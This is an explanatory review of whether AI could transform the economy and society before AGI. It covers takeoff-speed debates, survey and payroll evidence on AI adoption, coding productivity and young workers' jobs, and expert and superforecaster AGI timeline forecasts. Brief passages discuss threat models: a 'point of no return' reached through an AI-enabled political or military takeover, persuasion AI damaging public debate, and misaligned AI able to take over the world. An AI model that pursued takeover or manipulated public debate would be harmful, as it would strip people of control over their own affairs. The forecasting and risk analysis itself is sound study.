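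The argument is easy to accept for narrow transformation but contentious for radical transformation, partly because people define the terms differently. If thousands of specialized programs together did most of the world's jobs, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call that radical transformation without human-level AI, while other people would say the programs collectively amounted to AGI. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI must match the best experts leaves more time for transformation to come first than someone who thinks it need only match the median person, even if they expect the same events.

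It's unclear from history whether smaller changes come before larger ones. Steam power was an early driver of the industrial revolution, but nuclear weapons transformed war without directly leading to anything broader. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think a sudden advance could bring radical change without smaller changes first as a warning.

### Would a worse AGI be nearly as useful?

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the world would already look very different by the time AGI arrived. He reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of something before they can build a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would still have an enormous effect.

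Christiano also proposed calling takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts quotes a further condition, that output also double in eight years before it doubles in two. Doubling in eight years requires growth of 9% a year, doubling in four requires 19% and doubling in two requires 41%. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth in history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries.

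Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a technology with most of the parts of a later one may have almost none of its effect. For example, chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they can't travel even a tenth of the way to the moon. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows if it is 1.001 times as large. Someone looking back could call a reactor at 0.999 a gradual step toward one at 1.001, but the first would have produced far less power.

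Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected them for doing science, whereas companies deliberately make AI more useful, so its usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky countered that evolution didn't select humans for building spaceships either, but they gained that ability anyway, which suggests that a small change in design can sometimes bring very broad abilities. He also doubted that useful AI would get past regulation quickly enough to double the economy, since an AI that designs houses, for example, doesn't help much where building them is illegal.

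Events since then have favored Christiano on whether AI short of AGI can do valuable work. Genewein and colleagues list examples from 2026 in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But Yudkowsky had accepted that AI might be profitable before AGI, while denying that it would transform the economy before then. We can't yet use Christiano's test to decide who was right, because neither kind of doubling has happened.

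### What GDP could miss

Christiano's test may wrongly indicate a fast takeoff when AI is improving gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that a small, fast-growing AI sector may barely affect total economic output until just before it dominates the economy.

Suppose that AI accounts for 0.2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows 3% a year. Total output grows about 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 146% in the third. Output therefore doubles in a single year before it has doubled over a four-year period, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI sector grows at the same rate throughout. If that sector had only tripled each year, the takeoff would have counted as slow.

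The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a more basic objection to measuring transformation by growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that we should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come years before growth speeds up. To accelerate the whole economy, companies have to design products, test them and build factories, while a political or military takeover might need much less of this work. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction might pay for it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems secret, so that the wider economy never benefits.

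Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonization. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, 60 years before the usual starting date of the industrial revolution. A commenter replied that growth had already sped up by then. The population of the UK grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

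His objection counts against Christiano's test but not against the idea that transformation could come before AGI. Several of his scenarios need only limited AI tools and people willing to use them. For example, AI that is very good at persuasion could damage public debate so badly that societies can no longer solve hard problems together, even while GDP grows as usual.

### From $1 billion to $244,000

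Genewein and colleagues think that cheaper AI could transform society even if the best models stopped improving. If the cost of a fixed job falls by a factor of f each year, then

cost after n years = cost today / f^n

With the fourfold yearly fall that they estimate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost $1 billion / 4^6, or about $244,000, after six years. After ten years it would cost about $950. The result depends heavily on f:

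| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the $1 billion job after six years |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (better chips alone) | $88 million |
| 2-fold | $16 million |
| 4-fold | $244,000 |
| 4.5-fold (chips and methods together, before rounding down) | $120,000 |
| 10-fold (top of Gundlach and colleagues' range for benchmark prices) | $1,000 |

If methods improved for three years and then stopped, the job would still cost about $4.6 million after six years. Many organizations can spend $5 million on one job, far more than the few that can spend $1 billion.

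Genewein and colleagues call the outcome "Cognitive Industrialization". They expect automated mental work to become a commodity, available from many interchangeable suppliers, much as manufactured goods did through industrialization. They think some version of this is highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years, by which time the $1 billion job would cost just under $1 million.

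They also give reasons why the savings could be smaller. Much useful work may need newer and larger models, especially when people compete. If cheap AI lets more attackers look for security flaws, defenders have to spend more to find those flaws first. AI companies may also use much of the extra computing power for their own research.

A lower price also matters only where price was the obstacle. Suppose AI can draft a legal document for $20, but checking it takes $100 of a lawyer's time. After six years the AI's part costs half a cent, yet the total has fallen only from $120 to $100. For work like this, AI that made fewer mistakes would help much more than cheaper AI.

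### The hardest tasks limit the gain

The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). In their example, an economy produces only articles and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't help with construction, and the economy merely doubles in size.

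Amdahl's law gives that result if half the labor goes into each product and people always want the two in the same proportion. The same workforce then produces 1.98 times as much, provided most writers become builders. The gain would be larger if people would accept more articles in place of buildings.

Ramani and Wang point to housing, energy, transportation and healthcare, where regulation and complicated physical work hold back growth. These sectors make up more than a third of US GDP. If AI made everything else free, and people still wanted all goods in fixed proportions, output could not even triple. That would be a huge one-time gain, but the industrial revolution started growth that has continued since.

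The calculation limits how large the gain can be, but not how fast it can come. A tripling over 20 years is growth of less than 6% a year, while a tripling over four years is 32% a year, enough to satisfy the first part of Christiano's test. The calculation also has little bearing on narrow transformation, since an army can change how it fights even if construction doesn't become more productive.

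Some of the essay's technical claims have aged badly. Ramani and Wang suggested that OpenAI's delay in training GPT-5 might mean the company had lost some confidence in scaling, but GPT-5 came out two years later. Their social arguments have aged better because they depend less on what models can do. For instance, when they wrote the essay, the London Underground still paid its drivers nearly twice the national median wage, decades after the technology to replace at least part of the drivers' work became available.

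The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the case for slow change further, suggesting that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarize this view, even AGI might have no larger effects than the internet or smartphones, and those effects would come slowly enough for societies to adapt without major disruption. If so, it hardly matters whether transformation or AGI comes first, because there would be no radical transformation.

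But even Ramani and Wang expect AI to be transformative in the way the internet was. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the internet in the same class of technologies as electricity, so a change of that size would reach their middle level. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI will reach the highest level, and how quickly change will come.

### Adoption against the approach of AGI

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a rough idea of how much time society would have. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers would cross that gap in four years. They would need less than three years at 30-fold growth, and about six at 4.5-fold, the rate if investment stopped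 growing.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Davidson's own estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs to AI that can do all of them. In his model, the earlier systems also help with AI research, which makes AGI arrive sooner. The usefulness of AI short of AGI therefore counts partly against the premise about adoption. If these systems speed up AI research more than everything else, they shorten the time they have to transform society before AGI arrives.

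Three to six years is very little time for hospitals to reorganize or for builders to buy robots and get permits for them. Software companies need less time because they can add AI to products that people already use. Change before AGI is therefore more plausible in how people write programs, find information or make decisions than in how they build houses.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths along these lines:

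- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. AGI arrives in a world much like today's, with much the same institutions.
- **Turbocharged economy.** AI takes on longer and harder tasks across many industries, and research speeds up but still needs people. Some people become extremely rich while many lose their jobs, and an intelligence explosion begins only later.
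- **Epistemics first.** AI becomes part of the ordinary tools with which people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Depending on how well these tools work, people understand their situation much better or AI misleads them on a large scale.

Forethought suspects that changes in how people understand the world and make decisions will come before anything like superintelligence. It gives three reasons: today's systems seem close to being able to cause important changes, technology rarely advances in large jumps, and people can take up a product quickly once it becomes good enough. The third reason supports the premise about adoption, because years of slow uptake may end abruptly when a product becomes as reliable as customers need. But it doesn't establish whether AI will become that reliable in most kinds of work much before AGI. Yudkowsky would also reject the claim that technology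 rarely advances in large jumps.

Forethought also thinks people can influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Funders could support tools that help people coordinate or that automate AI safety work, so that these arrive before the most dangerous systems. This makes the order harder to forecast, since it depends partly on how people respond to the forecast.

### Two opposite ways to be wrong

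The argument could fail if AI improves so quickly that AGI arrives before lesser systems have had time to spread, as Yudkowsky expects and as happens on Forethought's silent path. It could also fail if lesser systems spread widely but run into obstacles that more and cheaper AI doesn't remove, and so never change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, as Ramani and Wang expect.

At first, impressive AI in an economy that grows at its usual rate could mean either that the hardest tasks are holding the economy back or that AGI is about to overtake adoption. We can't distinguish the two from growth figures, but we might from prices and spending. In the first case, the work that AI does well should become very cheap, while a growing share of spending goes to the work it does badly. In the second, AI's remaining weaknesses should disappear within a year or two, before most businesses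 have adjusted to the previous models.

The two cases also call for different preparations. On the silent path, Forethought would prioritize automating safety research and preparing for a coordinated slowdown, and leave most other problems until after AGI. Ramani and Wang think the most pressing harms are those that exist already or soon will, such as bias and misuse.

The case for change before AGI is strongest where AI can spread as software, or where a few governments or companies can use it without waiting for everyone else. Such uses could transform war or how people get information. A change as large as the industrial revolution would also require AI to overcome obstacles in physical work and regulation within the few years that Davidson's model allows, and cheaper computing alone gives little reason to expect that.

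## What AI has changed in the economy so far: observational studies

If AI can transform society before anyone builds AGI, today's systems should already be changing things that economists measure. More firms should be using AI, their staff should be getting more done, and eventually the economy should produce more for each hour of work. So far the clearest effect is on how much code programmers write. The effects become weaker, or harder to attribute to AI, as researchers look beyond code to finished software, profits, jobs and national output.

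Nearly all of this evidence is observational, meaning researchers didn't choose at random who got AI. People and firms that choose to use AI differ from those that don't, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Over those months, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

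These figures can't be compared with earlier ones because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". By that measure, about 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The bureau now asks about AI in any business function, so a firm that uses it only to draft emails can count.

The new wording produced a much higher estimate of AI use. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the new question, gives 32% for November to January. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to triple within weeks.

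Most firms that use AI don't use it widely. The bureau now asks about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms with AI use it in three or fewer.

Some other surveys find much higher adoption. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) survey of about 6,000 executives, says that about 69% of firms in four countries use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had all been through the bank's entrepreneurship program. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

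### More use, but no more firms reporting profits from it

More large companies are moving beyond trials of AI agents. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their company was "scaling" AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

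Of all respondents, 37% thought AI had added anything to their company's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant, and that share hadn't risen either. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

People may be wrong about their own productivity, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Or they may be right, but their company earns no more because the time they save goes into work that customers don't pay for. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it records opinions about both productivity and earnings.

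In the NBER survey, 89% of executives said AI had no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025. Executives reported an average gain of 0.29% in sales per employee over the three years. On average, they expected a further 1.4% by 2028, but 60% expected no effect.

To measure AI's effect on earnings properly, a company could give it to randomly chosen branches or teams first and compare their costs and sales with those of the others. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because more productive firms are more likely to adopt it, according to the NBER survey.

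### More code, fewer finished programs

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow the effect of AI much further in software than elsewhere. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the program.

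The company roughly met the target after ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. But some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore measured how much each developer's output changed after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as the target itself.

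Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. On a log scale, that is about half of the raw increase:

ln 1.46 / ln 2.09 = 0.378 / 0.737 = 51%

Even this estimate is uncertain. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain is about 22% by the same kind of comparison, but only 14% and 18% by two stricter methods, and neither lower figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think the stricter methods understate the gain, because they treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. Developers also chose how much to use AI, so the busiest may have used it more because they had more to do.

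The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI review tools took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that measure doesn't count faults that nobody had noticed yet.

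This company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains are probably higher than most companies could expect. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which could be due to chance.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for people who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

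| Measure of work | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues blame the work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing a program. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the standard formula is

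output = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the work AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises output by only 21%. With unlimited X, output rises by 26% and then stops, until people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their part.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on most of the four software marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. But total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

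App stores don't include the software that companies write for themselves. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI agents. Some of the missing output may therefore be in programs that were never released to the public.

Another estimate is far smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that used a program trained to recognize AI-written code in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, yet this raised code contributions by only 3.6%. The published data date from January 2026, so they can't include the latest agents. The study also covers developers in general, while Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who adopted AI tools. Either difference could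 explain much of the gap.

A company could settle much of this by giving AI to randomly chosen teams and following them for a year or more. Choosing teams would be better than choosing individuals, because when one programmer writes more code, others have more to review. The researchers would also have to track released products and how customers used them, not just changes to the code.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

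*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month to look for AI's effects on jobs. Occupations were divided into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

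Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, so if AI is the cause, layoff data alone would not reveal its effect.

Three findings make AI a plausible cause. The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computing jobs. Young workers' job losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help with tasks they still do themselves.

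But jobs exposed to AI also tend to need a degree. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and by 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. It may also remove the effect of something else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

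Remote work is another possible cause, since it can make inexperienced staff harder to train and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same remote-work measure to their own comparison, the 18-point difference shrank only to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI. One team uses payroll data and the other uses online profiles and job advertisements, and they identify junior workers differently. Neither team's comparison can show what caused the decline.

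The size of the effect is also in doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, where the true difference could have been zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed jobs.

To show that AI caused the gap, researchers would need to compare hiring at similar firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their need for staff. Even then, they could miss jobs lost at competitors that never adopted it. A trial that gave AI to every firm in some towns and to none in others would capture more of these losses, but no one is likely to run one.

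### What customers pay and what the economy produces

AI companies' revenue is some evidence of AI's effect on the economy, because customers presumably get something for their money. But even audited revenue measures only what customers spend, and they may be spending on experiments or on work that never becomes a product. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publicize an unaudited "run rate", which scales recent revenue up to a full year and can also mislead if the recent period was unusual.

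At the software company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Even if AI caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45. That may still be a bargain compared with an engineer's salary, but using the AI company's revenue to measure the growth in its customer's output would overstate it more than tenfold. Charging randomly chosen customers different prices would show how much they value the tools, but not whether the tools make them more productive.

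US output per hour worked rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, though the first three years of the later period came before ChatGPT's release.

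The timing since then doesn't support AI as a cause of faster productivity growth either. Productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report, so growth slowed while AI models were improving rapidly. AI might still have helped, if growth would otherwise have slowed more.

Workers' share of output fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Under Nordhaus's test for an approaching singularity, this share should fall as income shifts toward the owners of machines. But the share was already declining before the AI boom, so the record low is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

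National statistics are too noisy to reveal a small effect. The gain that executives reported to the NBER amounts to about 0.1% a year, while government statisticians revised their estimate of growth in a single quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%. A sudden rise in total US productivity would also always have several possible explanations, because there is only one US economy to study. Economists would have a better chance of detecting AI's effect if they compared many industries or regions where AI spread at different speeds for reasons unrelated to their growth.

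### Slow diffusion or the start of something faster?

Outside software, slow diffusion explains the data well. A general acceleration should lead more small firms to adopt AI and raise the share of companies that see an effect on earnings, but neither had happened by mid-2026. People also tend to expect change too soon. In 2025, the share of McKinsey respondents who predicted that AI would shrink their workforce was about twice the share who reported a year later that it had.

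Change is faster in software, and it is still accelerating. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and the full set of tools raises them by about 30%, so newer AI has helped developers finish products as well as write code. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers were about 1.5 times as productive after three months with AI and twice as productive after nine. If other companies follow the same path, those that have just adopted AI haven't yet had most of the benefit.

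Both descriptions can therefore be true, and if the faster one were spreading, it would take years to become clear in national figures. Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth and that this contribution doubles every year. After three years it would be 0.8 points, barely more than that one quarterly revision. A broader acceleration should be visible sooner in finished software and company earnings. If releases start to catch up with commits, and the share of respondents who see an effect on earnings rises from 37% to 50% or 60%, slow diffusion will be much harder to defend.

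## What forecasters predict, and how earlier forecasts fared

Economic statistics may take years to show whether AI is changing growth, so researchers have collected forecasts from AI scientists, people with good records of predicting other things, and specialists who model AI progress in detail. The median dates in the most recent forecasts range from 2028 to 2098, but the forecasters at the two ends were predicting different events.

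### Surveys, panels and individual forecasters

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. AI Impacts published its fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answers date from December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old when the survey appeared. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the top AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

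Survey respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people. They gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024, so in eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six that year, so part of the change may reflect who answered. The five-year shift since then is easier to interpret because the 2023 and 2024 surveys both used six venues.

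The combined date from a survey may not match any respondent's own view. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), both steps require judgment calls. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90% and another puts it at 10%. Averaging their curves gives a 50% chance by 2040, although neither researcher gave that estimate.

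The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead questions the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25%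 chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date is easy to misread without its condition. An 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all make a 40% chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional one has to reach 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the published dates. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't have to combine neatly.)

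The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the group's model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, so uncertainty in those horizons also affected the model's forecasts. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

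Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions about "weak" AGI and "strong" AGI, which must pass harder tests. In October 2022, the median forecast was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. Over five years, the site's average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*.

For comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022, with prizes for good reasoning. It asked when one AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning a difficult Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about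 AI timelines?*

| Event | Who answered | When | Median | Conditions and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Slightly earlier by August |
| Automated coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Slightly earlier by August |
| AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo | 2026 | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Ord | 2026 | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
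| HLMI | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 2042 | Has to be possible, not in use |
| AGI by FRI's definition | Superforecasters on FRI's panel | April–May 2026 | 2047 | If it comes before 2100 (80% chance) |
| AGI by FRI's definition | Experts on FRI's panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 | If it comes before 2100 (80% chance) |
| All occupations automatable | AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 2098 | Has to be possible, not in use |
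| Weak AGI | Metaculus | October 2022 | 2028 | Easier tests |
| Strong AGI | Metaculus | October 2022 | 2040 | Harder tests |
| AI that passes the XPT's four tests | XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 | 90% interval 2035 to 2120 |
| AI that passes the XPT's four tests | XPT experts | October 2022 | 2046 | 90% interval 2029 to 2097 |

Some researchers think AGI is already here. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, says that 22.3% thought it existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The median answer therefore falls in the next bracket, three to five years away. Oddly, fewer researchers (19.4%) said that current methods were enough to build AGI than said it already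 existed. The sample is too small and the definition too loose to compare the results with those of the larger surveys.

Few forecasts are about how fast AI will progress, as opposed to when it will reach some level. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes one exception, a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters on whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives median estimates of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

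Whether such a tripling of the pace has begun depends on the baseline. METR found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did in a period that began in March 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as they had earlier. Multiplying the two gives roughly four times the pace before April 2024, but only for one company and on tasks that are easy to check.

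### Wording can move a date by decades

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. Those respondents gave an even chance that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. It's hard to see how both dates could be right, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and AI that does every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, and Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the researchers really expected people to have such AI and then leave it unused for several generations.

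*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. It explains the gap by saying that full automation requires companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when the necessary machines *could* be built, whether or not anyone uses them. Respondents may have misread the definition in the same way, in which case 2098 is partly a forecast of adoption. The gap has narrowed from more than a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

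Sarma and colleagues report that the way a survey asks the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which HLMI has a given chance, such as 50%, and asks others for its chance by a given year. Groups of respondents give inconsistent answers to the two questions, though a careful forecaster would not. The eight-year gap between AI Impacts' 2042 and FRI's 2050 is therefore too small to treat as a real disagreement.

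Careful forecasters also contradict themselves. In a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The experts were more inconsistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The survey had no prizes and no team discussion.

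FRI asked its panel to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that panelists could not reject all three, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to pick one.

Panelists also predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. That could mean a 23% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid, or near certainty that about a quarter of the panel will say so however fast progress actually is. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported such answers as ordinary probabilities. After criticism, it corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

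### Forecasts of test scores have been too low

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2050 yet, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. The best substitute is to check forecasts of nearer-term events.

Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted how well models would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Models did better than most participants expected. The AI experts had put the chance of results this good at only 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and the superforecasters had underestimated progress more.

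Unlikely results do sometimes happen, and the experts gave one of these three a 43.5% chance, which is not far from even. The results also weren't independent, because one general improvement in models can raise every score at once, so the three misses should count as little more than one. The experts' probabilities would imply a 2% chance of all three results (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) only if the results were independent.

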